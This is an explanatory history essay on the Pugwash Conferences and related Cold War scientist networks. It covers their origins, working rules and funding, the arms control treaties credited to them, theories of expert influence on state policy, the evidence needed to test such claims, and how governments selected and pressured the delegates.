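# Pugwash and transnational scientist networks in Cold War arms control

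## What Pugwash was and how the scientists' meetings worked

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, or Pugwash, are private international meetings at which scientists and other experts discuss weapons of mass destruction and how to avoid war. They began in July 1957 in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and continue today. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with its longest-serving organiser, the physicist Joseph Rotblat. During the Cold War, the meetings gave American and Soviet scientists a rare chance to talk about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons outside official negotiations. Participants and historians have often credited them with helping to bring about the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs, weapons that intercept incoming missiles or their warheads) and the 1972 ban on biological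 weapons. Because the meetings were closed and had no official standing, they could affect a treaty only through the participants and the officials they could reach.

### From the Manifesto to the first meeting

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, code-named Castle Bravo, released far more energy than its designers expected, and radioactive fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone. The crew developed radiation sickness and one man died. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, trace the origins of Pugwash to the argument that followed, when scientists began to contradict official assurances that fallout did little harm.

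A month after the test the BBC invited two of the worried to discuss it on television. One was Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, then in his eighties. The other was Rotblat, who had left the wartime American bomb project in 1944 once it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own. Nickerson (2013), in *Taking a Stand*, reconstructs from Russell's letters what came next. In December 1954 Russell gave a BBC talk on the hydrogen bomb to an audience of perhaps seven million. The German physicist Max Born wrote to him in January to suggest that Nobel laureates sign a joint statement, and Russell took up the idea and asked Albert Einstein for help. He also worked closely with Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and open Communist, since a warning from people of opposed politics would be harder to dismiss. (Russell then left Born's name off the published version and had to issue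 a correction.)

Russell read the statement to the press at Caxton Hall in London on 9 July 1955, as Spaulding (2025) recounts in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*. Einstein had died in April, and signing the statement was his last public act. Nine of the eleven signatories already held Nobel Prizes. One signatory, Leopold Infeld of Poland, came from the Soviet bloc, and none came from the Soviet Union.

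*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) warned that a bomb could now be 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, and that fallout from a war with many such bombs might end the human race. The experts its signatories consulted thought this was possible, though none said it was certain, and those who knew most were the gloomiest. The signatories wanted to abolish war itself because they thought a treaty against hydrogen bombs would not survive the outbreak of one. Both sides would start building the bombs, since a side that had them would beat a side that did not. The signatories still wanted such a treaty as a first step, because it would lower tension and make each side less afraid of a surprise attack.

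The eleven people who signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto did not fully agree on its wording. Joliot-Curie wanted to renounce war only "as a means of settling differences between States", which would not have covered revolutions. The American geneticist Hermann Muller insisted that nuclear disarmament go together with a balanced reduction of all other arms. All eleven agreed, in the opening sentence, that scientists should meet in conference to assess the danger, and Pugwash grew from that proposal.

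Finding a place and the money took two years. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist in Cleveland, wrote to Russell within days. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) reports that Eaton offered to pay for the conference if it met at his lodge in Pugwash, his home village. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis made a similar offer for Monte Carlo. Russell's circle did not want money with conditions and planned instead to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, but the Suez Crisis made travel precarious and the plan collapsed. Russell and Rotblat then went back to Eaton, but insisted that he keep the scientists' conference separate from the other gatherings he held at the lodge.

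Twenty-two people from ten countries came to Pugwash in July 1957. McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference* lists seven Americans, three Soviets, three Japanese, two Britons, two Canadians and one person each from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Fourteen were physicists, according to Pugwash's participant lists (1958), and one, David Cavers, was a professor of law. Russell did not attend but sent a recorded message.

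The participants split into three committees, on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists, and each drafted a report for the full conference. In the Pugwash statement of July 1957, they judged the hazard from past tests to be small compared with natural hazards, but uneven enough around the world to need watching. They warned that a general nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people outright. They thought the greatest danger was a local war between two smaller countries that drew in the United States and the Soviet Union on opposite sides. Like the signatories of 1955, they called for an end to war, but they did not expect trust to appear suddenly, and they argued that even small agreements in limited fields could be very important. The statement carries twenty names, but not those of the physicists Leo Szilard and John Foster, who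 also attended.

### The working rules

Participants attended Pugwash meetings as individuals. Rotblat liked to say that they represented "nobody but ourselves", although communist governments selected and briefed the scientists they allowed to travel. The rule let a physicist try out an idea on the other side without committing a government to it, and a government could ignore the idea without having to reject it.

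Attendance was by invitation only, and there was no membership. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, explain that people called themselves "Pugwashites" after attending a single conference, and that one invitation did not guarantee another. The meetings still grew, from 22 participants in 1957 to 175 in London in 1962. By 1967, about 430 scientists had attended at least one.

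A typical conference lasted three to five days. Participants circulated papers in advance and then debated them in plenary sessions that resembled an academic meeting. They spoke on the understanding that nobody would attribute remarks outside the room, a convention now known as the Chatham House rule. The organisers also deliberately set aside small rooms for impromptu talks and filled the evenings with banquets, concerts and walks, where people could speak even more freely. Kraft and Sachse nevertheless report constant posturing along bloc lines, especially during international crises.

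The slogan for the meetings was "private but not secret". Participants usually issued a public statement of findings and recommendations at the end of a conference. The organisers sent the fuller proceedings to past participants and heads of government but kept them from the press. This discretion has left historians with few detailed records. Minutes of the leadership's meetings are often little more than a list of agenda points, and the leaders preferred to settle delicate matters by telephone or in person.

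As the conferences grew, detailed work moved into smaller groups. Working groups became a routine part of the programme in 1961. In 1964, at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, the organisers added study groups to look more closely at particular subjects, including biological weapons and European security. According to British Pugwash, the organisation's British arm, one working group at the 1967 conference reviewed the American and Soviet drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and developed proposals to make them more acceptable.

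A small group ran the organisation, despite the talk of informality. In December 1957 Russell, Rotblat, the British physicist Cecil Powell, the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn met in London as a Continuing Committee. The committee chose the venues, topics and guests. It expanded in 1958 to nine members, three each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, and from 1962 it also included scientists from Eastern Europe, Western Europe and either India or Japan. Rotblat served as Secretary General from 1959 to 1973 and held the only permanent seat.

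National groups sat below the committee, which began calling for them in 1958. There were ten by 1962 and about thirty a decade later, and British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?* still puts the number of countries at more than thirty. Each group followed nuclear developments at home, reported to the committee every year and paid it a contribution. The leadership repeatedly declined to register Pugwash as a formal non-governmental organisation, and registered it only in 1991.

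The founders had three aims: to influence governments, to open a channel between scientists and to educate the public. These were hard to pursue together. In a 1959 letter to Rotblat, quoted by Sachse, Rabinowitch explained that scientists who wanted to rouse world opinion could ignore doubts about their respectability, but those who wanted to carry ideas between governments needed the trust of the establishment on both sides. He cared more about the second task. Western scientists who answered a questionnaire mostly favoured small meetings on specific problems, while their Soviet colleagues overwhelmingly preferred large open ones that would influence public opinion. Small private meetings prevailed for the time being. In the early 1960s Western governments began to see some use in the conferences, and people close to power, such as the Harvard strategist Henry Kissinger and the British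 defence adviser Solly Zuckerman, began to attend.

### Money, and the break with Eaton

Eaton alone funded the first two conferences, and his assistant Betty Royon ran the office that typed, copied and mailed the papers. Austrian funds covered most of the third conference, at Kitzbühel and Vienna in September 1958, but the Americans still had to raise their own travel costs. About a dozen donors gave $24,000, including $10,000 from Eaton. The organisers managed the fourth meeting without him and it went badly, partly because it lacked proper administration, so they held the fifth at his lodge again a few weeks later, and he paid for it.

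Eaton was useful but also a serious problem. He kept holding his own retreats under the Pugwash name, and neither he nor the newspapers took much care to distinguish them from the scientists' conferences. He praised the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in public. On American television in 1958, he compared domestic surveillance in the United States unfavourably with Hitler's. In May 1960, the day after Khrushchev openly insulted President Eisenhower in Paris over the collapse of a summit, Eaton and his wife Anne chatted with Khrushchev at Orly airport in front of press cameras. That July he accepted the Lenin Peace Prize at a ceremony in Pugwash.

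The final provocation was a wire report of 13 September 1960 in which Eaton announced that the next session of "his" scientists' conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department had refused to let Chinese physicists attend. The three American members of the Continuing Committee, Rabinowitch, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, replied with a public letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited. They wrote that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor decided their content, and that from now on he could attend as a guest but could not pay for them.

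Sachse attributes the timing to American politics. A presidential campaign was under way, and several American scientists had withdrawn from the planned Moscow meeting because they feared attack at home. The physicist Jerome Wiesner, who was likely to become John F. Kennedy's science adviser, told the committee that two years of work to win the US government's support were about to succeed. The Soviet chemist Aleksandr Topchiev thought a competent press officer could have dealt with Eaton, but the Americans valued access to Washington more than Eaton's money. They also wanted to drop the name Pugwash, but lost that argument.

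Pugwash was short of money for years. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, quotes figures for the American group. Its leaders estimated in 1963 that they needed a budget of $50,000, roughly $410,000 in 2019 money, but in most years they made do with about half of that. In 1964 they took in $21,000 and spent all but $500. In October 1965 their coming expenses exceeded the money they could count on by about $9,000. The Ford Foundation then began to help, at one point giving about $20,000 a year.

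These sums cover only the American group, which ran on very little money, and not Pugwash as a whole. In the 1960s the host country's academy of sciences normally paid for the annual conference, and each national group paid for its own scientists' travel. No published total includes Soviet spending.

### Related channels, and some terms

Pugwash was one of several routes by which American and Soviet experts met. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists it alongside four of the five bodies below and describes the first, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group (SADS), as its two-country offshoot. The body it does not list is a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. People moved between these bodies, so it is hard to credit an idea to any one of them.

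| Channel | Dates | Members | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-American Disarmament Study group (SADS) | 1964 to the mid-1970s | A small set of American and Soviet scientists and strategists, many of them Pugwashites | Confidential two-sided talks on strategic weapons, including missile defence |
| Dartmouth Conferences | From 1960 | Prominent American and Soviet citizens: writers, scholars, business people, former officials | Broad discussion of relations between the two countries |
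| Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) | From 1980 | Scientists and former officials under the US National Academy of Sciences, with counterparts from the Soviet Academy | Regular technical talks on arms control |
| International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) | From 1980 | Doctors, led at first by the cardiologists Bernard Lown and Evgenii Chazov | Public warning about the medical effects of nuclear war |
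| International School on Disarmament and Research on Conflicts (ISODARCO) | From 1966 | Physicists and other specialists, with younger researchers, organised from Italy | Courses and discussion on arms control |

Writers on diplomacy classify such contacts by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials, Track II talks are among private experts only, and Track 1.5 talks mix the two. The American diplomat Joseph Montville introduced the term "track two" around 1981, after Pugwash had begun. Pugwash usually counts as Track II, though a session that included a serving adviser such as Zuckerman was close to Track 1.5, despite the rule that participants attended as individuals.

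A back channel is a private route for passing messages between governments outside normal diplomacy. Any of these meetings could serve as one while a participant was carrying such a message. Most of the time nobody was, and the participants were arguing about verification or missile defence on their own behalf.

### The agreements for which Pugwash receives credit

Two lists made by insiders cover most of the claims about Pugwash's influence. The first comes from a report on Pugwash's first fifteen years that the physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet Pugwashite, drew up for the Soviet Academy of Sciences in September 1972. Evangelista reproduces the agreements that Millionshchikov traced to Pugwash proposals. British Pugwash gives a longer list in its current brochure.

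- 1963: the Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Both lists.
- 1968: the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them. Both lists.
- 1971: the Seabed Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor. Millionshchikov's list only.
- 1972: the ABM Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. Both lists.
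- 1972: the first Strategic Arms Limitation (SALT I) agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Both lists.
- 1972: the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. Both lists.
- 1987: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. British Pugwash credits a study group with helping to set the stage.
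- 1990: the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft. British Pugwash credits the same study group.
- 1993: the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires their destruction. British Pugwash traces its framework to workshops that began in 1959.

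## Theories of how scientists' talks could change state policy, and how to test them

Millionshchikov and British Pugwash credit the scientists' meetings with later treaties. But a proposal that came before a treaty did not necessarily cause it, since governments had other advisers and their own reasons to sign. In the early 1990s, several political scientists tried to explain how private experts could change state policy on a subject as closely guarded as nuclear weapons. Their arguments help clarify what must be shown to credit Pugwash with a treaty.

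### Experts as a source of ideas

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, asked how leaders work out their country's interests when they do not understand the problem in front of them. He argued that they may turn to an epistemic community, which he defined as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. The members may come from several disciplines, but they share:

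- values, which give them a reason to act
- beliefs about cause and effect, which connect possible policies to the results they want
- standards of proof, which they set among themselves
- a policy project, which they pursue presumably because they think it will improve human welfare

Haas required a group to have all four traits to count as an epistemic community. Economists as a profession lack the shared values, though the followers of Keynes might qualify. A lobby has shared values but no shared beliefs about causes. Haas thought that members of an epistemic community, unlike a lobby, would withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs.

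Pugwash as a whole fits this definition badly because its guest list changed and its aims were divided. It is easier to think of it as a place where members of such communities met. Haas allowed for this, since he thought national communities could become transnational through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contact.

In Haas's account, experts gain influence when leaders are uncertain. Leaders often do not notice how little they understand, and may seek help only after a crisis or a failed policy. Experts can then explain cause and effect, point to interests the leaders had overlooked and rule out some of the options. Haas was studying the influence of advice, so his theory does not require the experts to be right.

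He acknowledged that studies of scientists' effect on American policy had found at best a slight and passing influence. Other scholars had looked at informal alliances between officials of different governments, but could not show that these had any independent effect on outcomes. The alliances also faded as an issue became politically important, which makes such an effect on nuclear weapons seem less likely.

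Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the concept to nuclear arms control in the same special issue. He argues that because nobody had experienced a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, leaders had to base their expectations on theories and models, which an American community of experts supplied. The community included physicists who had worked in the wartime laboratories, economists such as Thomas Schelling, and members of the President's Science Advisory Committee. Adler describes several factions that agreed on enough to oppose rivals such as the strategists who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won.

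The US government then selected this community's ideas as the basis for negotiating with the Soviet Union. The ideas spread to Soviet experts and officials, and the two governments eventually built them into the 1972 ABM Treaty. Adler compares the process to evolution because politicians select among ideas, and the ones they choose survive and spread.

Pugwash and SADS could matter most in bringing the ideas to the Soviet Union. If Adler is right, the ideas originated mainly in the United States, and often inside its government. Jerome Wiesner, for example, recalled that he changed his mind while directing the staff of the Gaither study, an official review of American defences in 1957. The study convinced him that the country could not protect its population in a nuclear war.

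The ideas could also have spread in other ways. Schelling published a short version of his theory in a 1961 book that a Soviet analyst could in principle have read without meeting an American. Official negotiators could have explained it too. To credit the private meetings, a historian has to show that they conveyed ideas that the books and diplomats did not, conveyed them sooner, or made them more believable.

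Researchers who pick cases in which scientists were active and an agreement followed will also tend to overestimate how often the scientists mattered. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept of epistemic communities had developed little since 1992 and that most research looked at groups of scientists in single case studies.

### Why a closed state might listen

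Evangelista (1995), in *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia*, set out to explain why Soviet and American scientists got a hearing on Soviet security policy. Scholars of the 1970s had expected foreign private groups to have influence mainly in democracies and mainly on subjects other than security, which made Soviet security policy about the least promising target.

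His explanation is based on how the state makes decisions. In a centralised government, outsiders have few ways to influence policy and need the help of somebody who can reach the top leaders. Once those leaders accept an idea, however, few people can block it. In the United States, outsiders can approach members of Congress, agencies and newspapers, but any of these may also obstruct the policy later. Risse-Kappen (1994), in *Ideas do not float freely*, writes that private networks in any country have to gain access to the political system and then help build a "winning coalition" behind the policy. He used differences in how these two steps work in each country to explain why similar ideas about security had different effects in the Soviet Union, West Germany and the United States.

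The Soviet Union provided a test when its political system opened up after 1989. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, examined nuclear testing and strategic defences before and after that change. He found that supporters of disarmament had considerable success in the 1980s, but that afterwards they were freer to promote their policies and less able to get the government to carry them out. Evangelista opens his chapter by quoting a possible explanation from the former Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze, who said that people carry out orders from above only if they share the centre's interests or are bound to it by obedience and fear.

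This comparison is better than most because the country and the issues stay the same. But besides the change in the structure of the state, the Cold War ended, the economy shrank and the Soviet Union broke up, and each of these could have made a disarmament proposal harder to carry out.

The theory can also become circular. If a historian infers that a leader was receptive from the fact that the leader adopted the idea, no outcome could count against the theory. As a sensible precaution, Evangelista planned for his larger study to compare issues on which transnational groups were active with issues on which they were not, and to include cases in which Soviet policy did not moderate. The book, *Unarmed Forces* (1999), follows Soviet and Russian policy from Khrushchev to Yeltsin, and Evangelista concludes that the groups were sometimes crucial.

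Risse-Kappen accepts much of this but hesitates to call the Soviet reformers of the 1980s an epistemic community, because shared values united them more than shared knowledge did and their expertise was disputed at home. They gained recognition as experts only when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and began to rely on them. This is awkward for Haas's theory, because experts' authority can hardly explain why a leader chose them if they got that authority from being chosen.

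### Power, cost and interest

Realist political scientists explain what states do by their power and interests. One realist account of arms control holds that a government limits a weapon because the weapon costs too much, works badly or provokes a stronger rival, and that experts then supply a respectable justification for a decision leaders have already made.

Haas noted that leaders sometimes ask for advice to justify a policy they already want, and can later share the blame with the experts if it fails. He added that experts brought in this way may still push the policy in a direction the leaders did not intend. Leaders could use a statement from an international conference the same way they use an adviser's memo.

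Much of the writing on Gorbachev makes this argument. Snyder (1988) argued that Gorbachev's domestic reforms needed cheaper military policies and calmer relations with the West, so Gorbachev and his allies put forward strategic ideas that suited the reforms. He also thought radical change in military policy had become possible largely because the armed forces had lost their former influence in the ruling coalition. According to *New political thinking reassessed* (1993), the few Western scholars who discussed Gorbachev's ideas in theoretical terms tended to treat them as a new official ideology, meant to justify changes forced by economic problems. A popular American version credits Ronald Reagan, whose military spending and missile defence plan supposedly drove the Soviet Union towards bankruptcy. In a review of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, Abrams (2001) calls that a conservative myth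 and thinks Evangelista made a strong case for the scientists.

Risse-Kappen's reply to the realists, which is more useful than the argument about myths, is that outside pressure cannot explain the specific content of the change in Soviet policy. A government short of money can cut its army, squeeze consumers, threaten its neighbours or negotiate, and the shortage does not determine which it does. On this view, Soviet leaders wanted relief because it was in their interest, but their ideas led them to the kind they chose.

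That seems right, but it leaves less room for the scientists' influence than it may appear to, because cost can also settle the content of a policy. A government looking for savings will often give up a weapon that is expensive and does not work. Historians can test the two explanations, state interest and scientists' influence, against the files. If interest was enough, officials should already have been moving towards the new policy before the scientists reached them, and the scientists' arguments should appear mainly in public speeches. If the scientists mattered, officials should have changed their private arguments after the contact, in a direction that their earlier interests did not require.

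### What a meeting can do

People who say that a dialogue "worked" may mean that it carried messages, transferred ideas or produced joint technical work. A dialogue can succeed at any one of these and fail at the others.

A participant who carries a message does not have to persuade anyone, but one government must stand behind the message and another must believe it is genuine. Transferring an idea is harder, because somebody has to change their view of how the world works, for example of how an opponent would respond to a new defence. In joint technical work, the participants produce something neither side had before, such as a measurement or an inspection method. Rotblat proposed something close to this in January 1960, when he wrote to the Soviet chemist Aleksandr Topchiev suggesting a Pugwash meeting in Geneva that might help resolve technical disagreements in the official test-ban talks.

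Whichever function is at issue, the claim that a dialogue changed policy depends on a chain of five links:

1. **Contact.** The participants met or corresponded, and they discussed the matter in question.
2. **Changed minds.** Somebody learned or came to believe something new. For a message this may be only what the other government is prepared to do, and for technical work it may be that a method is practical.
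3. **Access to leaders.** That person could reach the people who made the decision, directly or through an adviser they trusted.
4. **A changed decision.** The government then did something different from what it had been going to do.
5. **No other sufficient cause.** Cost, military failure, pressure from allies or ordinary diplomacy would not have produced the same decision anyway.

A case that establishes all five links shows counterfactual influence, meaning that the outcome would have been different or less likely without the talks. Most claims for Pugwash have strong evidence of contact but progressively weaker evidence for the later links. Even if the last link fails, talks may have hastened a treaty that was coming anyway or changed its terms, but these are smaller claims that need their own evidence.

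Some claims do not rely on the chain. Kraft and colleagues borrow the political scientist James Voorhees's distinction between direct influence on policy and indirect influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make it. They think Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence. They cite messages from heads of state at its conferences in the 1960s, and later acknowledgements from Henry Kissinger and Gorbachev, as signs of its standing. These suggest that governments found the meetings worth encouraging, but a government can send a greeting with almost no effort or risk. A claim about the climate of opinion is also very hard to refute.

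### What the sources can prove

Suppose that at a private meeting in May 1966 an American engineer tells a Soviet engineer that satellites could verify a ban on a certain type of coastal radar, and that in November the Soviet government proposes the ban.

Minutes of the meeting would prove the contact and perhaps what the American said. They would not prove that the Soviet engineer believed it.

Twenty-five years later the American writes in a memoir that the idea came as a revelation to his colleague, who took it straight to Moscow. He is a good witness to the conversation, but he couldn't see what happened in the Kremlin. He also has an obvious reason to remember the evening as important, and people whose conversations had no effect tend not to write about them. The Soviet engineer knows more about his own change of mind and whom he told, but he may want some credit too. Interviews have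 the same problems. Evangelista interviewed Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1988 and Paul Doty of Harvard in 1993, sixteen and twenty-one years after the ABM Treaty. Insiders wrote several of the histories of Pugwash, so a later book that agrees with a memoir may just be repeating it.

A July 1966 memo from the Soviet engineer to the defence ministry would be better evidence than either memoir, because he wrote it before anyone knew the outcome and it connects his views to people with power. Haas suggests that in fields that use equations, scholars can identify members of a community by comparing the variables and equations in their models. A match would help here but would not prove borrowing, because radar obeys the same physics in both countries and the Soviet engineer could have reached the American's result alone. If the memo repeats an arithmetical mistake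 that the American made in May, the case that the engineer borrowed the result is much stronger. Even then, he may have held the view for years and cited a foreigner because it was useful.

State archives might contain the decision itself. In the former Central Committee archive, Evangelista found Rotblat's letter of January 1960, a proposal from the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the geophysicist Evgenii Fedorov to send a delegation to Geneva, and an item on the subject from the Secretariat's agenda for 23 February. Such papers are excellent evidence of who asked whom and when, but weaker evidence of motive, since an official who wants permission to travel will describe the trip in terms his superiors like. The lack of a document doesn't prove much either, because many nuclear files remain classified. Risse-Kappen warns that tracing the influence of such networks takes extensive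 data on how governments reached their decisions.

Negotiating records and diplomatic cables are usually more reliable for dates. In the example, they could show that Soviet diplomats received new instructions in October and what the diplomats asked for in return, but often not why Moscow had changed its position. If the two engineers had tested satellite photographs together, their results could show that verification was practical, but not that any leader had read the results.

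Now suppose that a historian finds a budget paper from March 1966, two months before the engineers' meeting, showing that the Soviet finance ministry had already decided to scrap the radar. The meeting could not have caused that decision, but it might still explain why Moscow offered a treaty instead of dismantling the radar quietly and receiving nothing in return.

Haas recommends comparing places with and without an active group of experts, and periods before and after the group became active. In this case, the historian might look for a second radar that was equally expensive and unreliable but that the engineers never discussed. If Moscow also offered to ban that radar in November, the dinner in May probably made little difference.

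## How far governments controlled the scientists

A private meeting can change policy only if some participants are free to learn from it and report what they learned at home. If the Soviet scientists at Pugwash only recited their instructions, talking to them revealed little more than the Soviet press did. For years historians had to judge this mostly from what participants wrote about themselves. In 2018 Kraft and colleagues published studies of Pugwash in six countries, including China, Czechoslovakia and Japan. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) added the Soviet Union and the United States. Their contributors used party and academy files and the scientists' letters, and found much more government involvement than Rotblat's "nobody but ourselves" suggests.

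### How Moscow chose and watched its delegates

The Soviet leadership took an interest before the first Pugwash conference. In April 1955 Russell sent his draft manifesto to one Soviet scientist, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. Skobel'tsyn replied in June that he was cautiously in favour but wanted to meet and edit the text first. The Presidium of the Communist Party's Central Committee, the small group that ran the country, approved his reply. Russell released the manifesto in July without the meeting, which may be why no Soviet scientist signed it.

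*Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher 2020), a chapter in the volume edited by Kraft and Sachse, follows the Soviet group through its own files up to 1960. The party leadership approved all four members of the delegation to the first conference. Aleksandr Topchiev, who led it, was a former deputy minister and had been a party member since 1932. He held two of the top posts in the Academy of Sciences and sometimes reported on his travels directly to Khrushchev. Skobel'tsyn and the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin went with him. The fourth member, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially Topchiev's translator and aide but also monitored the meeting for the KGB.

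Delegates usually travelled with written directives from the Academy's governing board. For the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in spring 1958, the directives ran to twelve pages. The delegates had to win the other scientists' support for a ban on nuclear weapons and tests, point to the Sputnik satellites as the start of a new era, and maintain that civil nuclear power did not endanger health. At Kitzbühel that September, they had to seek a condemnation of American and British military action in the Middle East. At Baden, near Vienna, in 1959, they were told to demand an immediate and permanent end to all tests and to rebut Western doubts about whether control measures would work.

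The party also planned to use Pugwash at home. In the summer of 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, argued that scientists' opinions carried great weight with the public and the party should take advantage of this. On 2 August the Central Committee ordered extensive press coverage of Pugwash and a mass meeting in Moscow. By 13 August a total of 198 Soviet scientists had signed a statement backing the government's latest proposal, a halt to nuclear testing with no inspections. On 6 September more than 2,000 scientists and scholars gathered in the House of Unions, where the chemist Nikolai Semenov declared that they and their government held the same view.

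### Two audiences

Lüscher thinks the Soviet delegates were loyal both to the party and to their colleagues abroad, rather than simply mouthpieces. These loyalties were often compatible because the party and most Pugwashites wanted a test ban. But the delegates had to convince Western scientists that they had some influence in Moscow, and the party that they had kept to its line. When they wrote for the party they used its vocabulary, a skill that Lüscher, borrowing from the historian Stephen Kotkin, calls "speaking bolshevik".

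When Topchiev read out a telegram from Khrushchev at Kitzbühel, some Western participants took it as proof that the Soviet scientists only repeated their government's position. Topchiev later told the Soviet Academy of Sciences that his delegation had persuaded these participants that the telegram instead showed how much influence scientists had on the government. He may have exaggerated, and his account flattered the people who mattered to him.

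The two accounts of the Moscow conference in late 1960 differ even more. In public, the participants described their discussions as cordial and constructive. In their internal report, the Soviet delegates complained of American accusations from the first day and named the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty as a repeat offender. A historian can't simply prefer the internal report, because although the participants were protecting the conferences in their public statement, the Soviet delegates were also protecting themselves by reporting that they had fought back.

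Topchiev also had some say over which foreign ideas reached the leadership and how they were presented. In September 1959 Leo Szilard sent Khrushchev a Pugwash paper on how the United States and the Soviet Union might live with nuclear weapons if each could destroy the other's cities. This contradicted the official Soviet demand for complete disarmament. Topchiev forwarded the paper to the Central Committee in October, calling it a "cynical price list" of cities. He advised against printing it in the Soviet press because editors would have to attack it, which would harm relations with a useful contact.

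### Pressure on the Americans

The American government did not choose the American participants. Some of them still kept in close touch with the White House at times, partly because Soviet scientists then took them more seriously, as Matthew Evangelista explains in the introduction to Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*. Jerome Wiesner reported to President Eisenhower and his science advisers after Lac Beauport, and to the State Department after the Moscow conference, weeks before he became Kennedy's science adviser.

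The State Department wanted more distance from Pugwash, and in the early 1960s it barred advisory board members of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the government's own arms control office, from pursuing bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. The rule applied to the people who could most easily have brought ideas from those contacts back to Washington.

Congress was openly hostile. In May 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, chaired by the Connecticut Democrat Thomas Dodd, released a staff analysis of the conferences. Dodd's staff argued that Western scientists could not compete with their communist counterparts, who were bound by party dogma and intended to use the meetings for Soviet purposes. They treated the Americans as dupes rather than traitors and emphasized Eaton's money. Paul Rubinson, who wrote the chapter on the American group in Kraft and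 Sachse, notes that the staff relied on friendly articles in left-wing papers such as the *Daily Worker*. Those articles are weak evidence, since a communist newspaper might praise a disarmament conference whoever ran it. The directives that Lüscher found support Dodd's case much more strongly.

The analysis did little damage at first, because the Kennedy administration valued scientists' advice. In 1963, however, conservative senators returned to the theme in hearings on the test ban treaty, claiming that Soviet scientists had lied to Wiesner in Moscow in 1960 while their side was planning new tests. The Soviet Union did resume testing in September 1961. Even if the government was already planning this when Wiesner visited, the scientists may have been honest but unaware of it, which is a risk with any unofficial source.

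Pugwash's relations with Washington cooled under President Johnson. In September 1964 Doty and Wiesner cabled from the conference at Karlovy Vary to ask for a presidential greeting of the kind Kennedy had sent. The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, refused. A State Department official had warned him in a handwritten note that congressional criticism of Pugwash could hurt Johnson in an election year. Rubinson doubts that the danger was real, because nobody had mentioned Pugwash in the *Congressional Record* in 1963 or 1964.

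The organisers of the Karlovy Vary conference told the press that a working group had unanimously opposed the multilateral force, an American plan for a nuclear force shared among NATO members. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's ambassador at large for Soviet affairs, called the outcome a "one-sided endorsement of Soviet policies". Bernard Feld, the MIT physicist who led the American group, answered that talking to some of the best scientists in Eastern Europe was worth a small propaganda gain for Moscow.

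By early 1965, according to British Foreign Office papers, the State Department was discreetly briefing American participants but sending no official representative, so that it could more easily disown the results. It had also considered cutting off funds. Feld had no government directives, but the pressure had some effect on him. After the Venice conference that spring, he told Rabinowitch that he had taken a more "establishment" line than he normally would have, because people in Washington regarded the meeting as a test. Thompson complained about the Venice statements anyway.

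American Pugwashites worried about the suspicion that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) funded Pugwash. Early in 1967 the *New York Times* reported that the agency had secretly funded a wide range of academic, student and other organisations. Feld assured his colleagues that the CIA's front foundations had all turned Pugwash down, and joked that the agency must have thought them too unreliable or too ineffectual. Rabinowitch thought Pugwash might have received $3,500 from the Kaplan Fund, a foundation that had channelled CIA money, though perhaps before it began to do so. He knew of no attempt by the CIA to influence Pugwash. A private donor, the Ford Foundation, did try to influence it. In 1960 Ford's representatives said that a grant would require replacing the American leadership, meaning Rabinowitch, with more "reliable" people such as Doty. The group changed nothing, and Ford still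 paid for the next conference.

### China and Czechoslovakia

Other communist governments ran their delegations much as the Soviet government did. According to Kraft and Sachse's summary, Chinese and Czechoslovak officials selected scientists they considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards.

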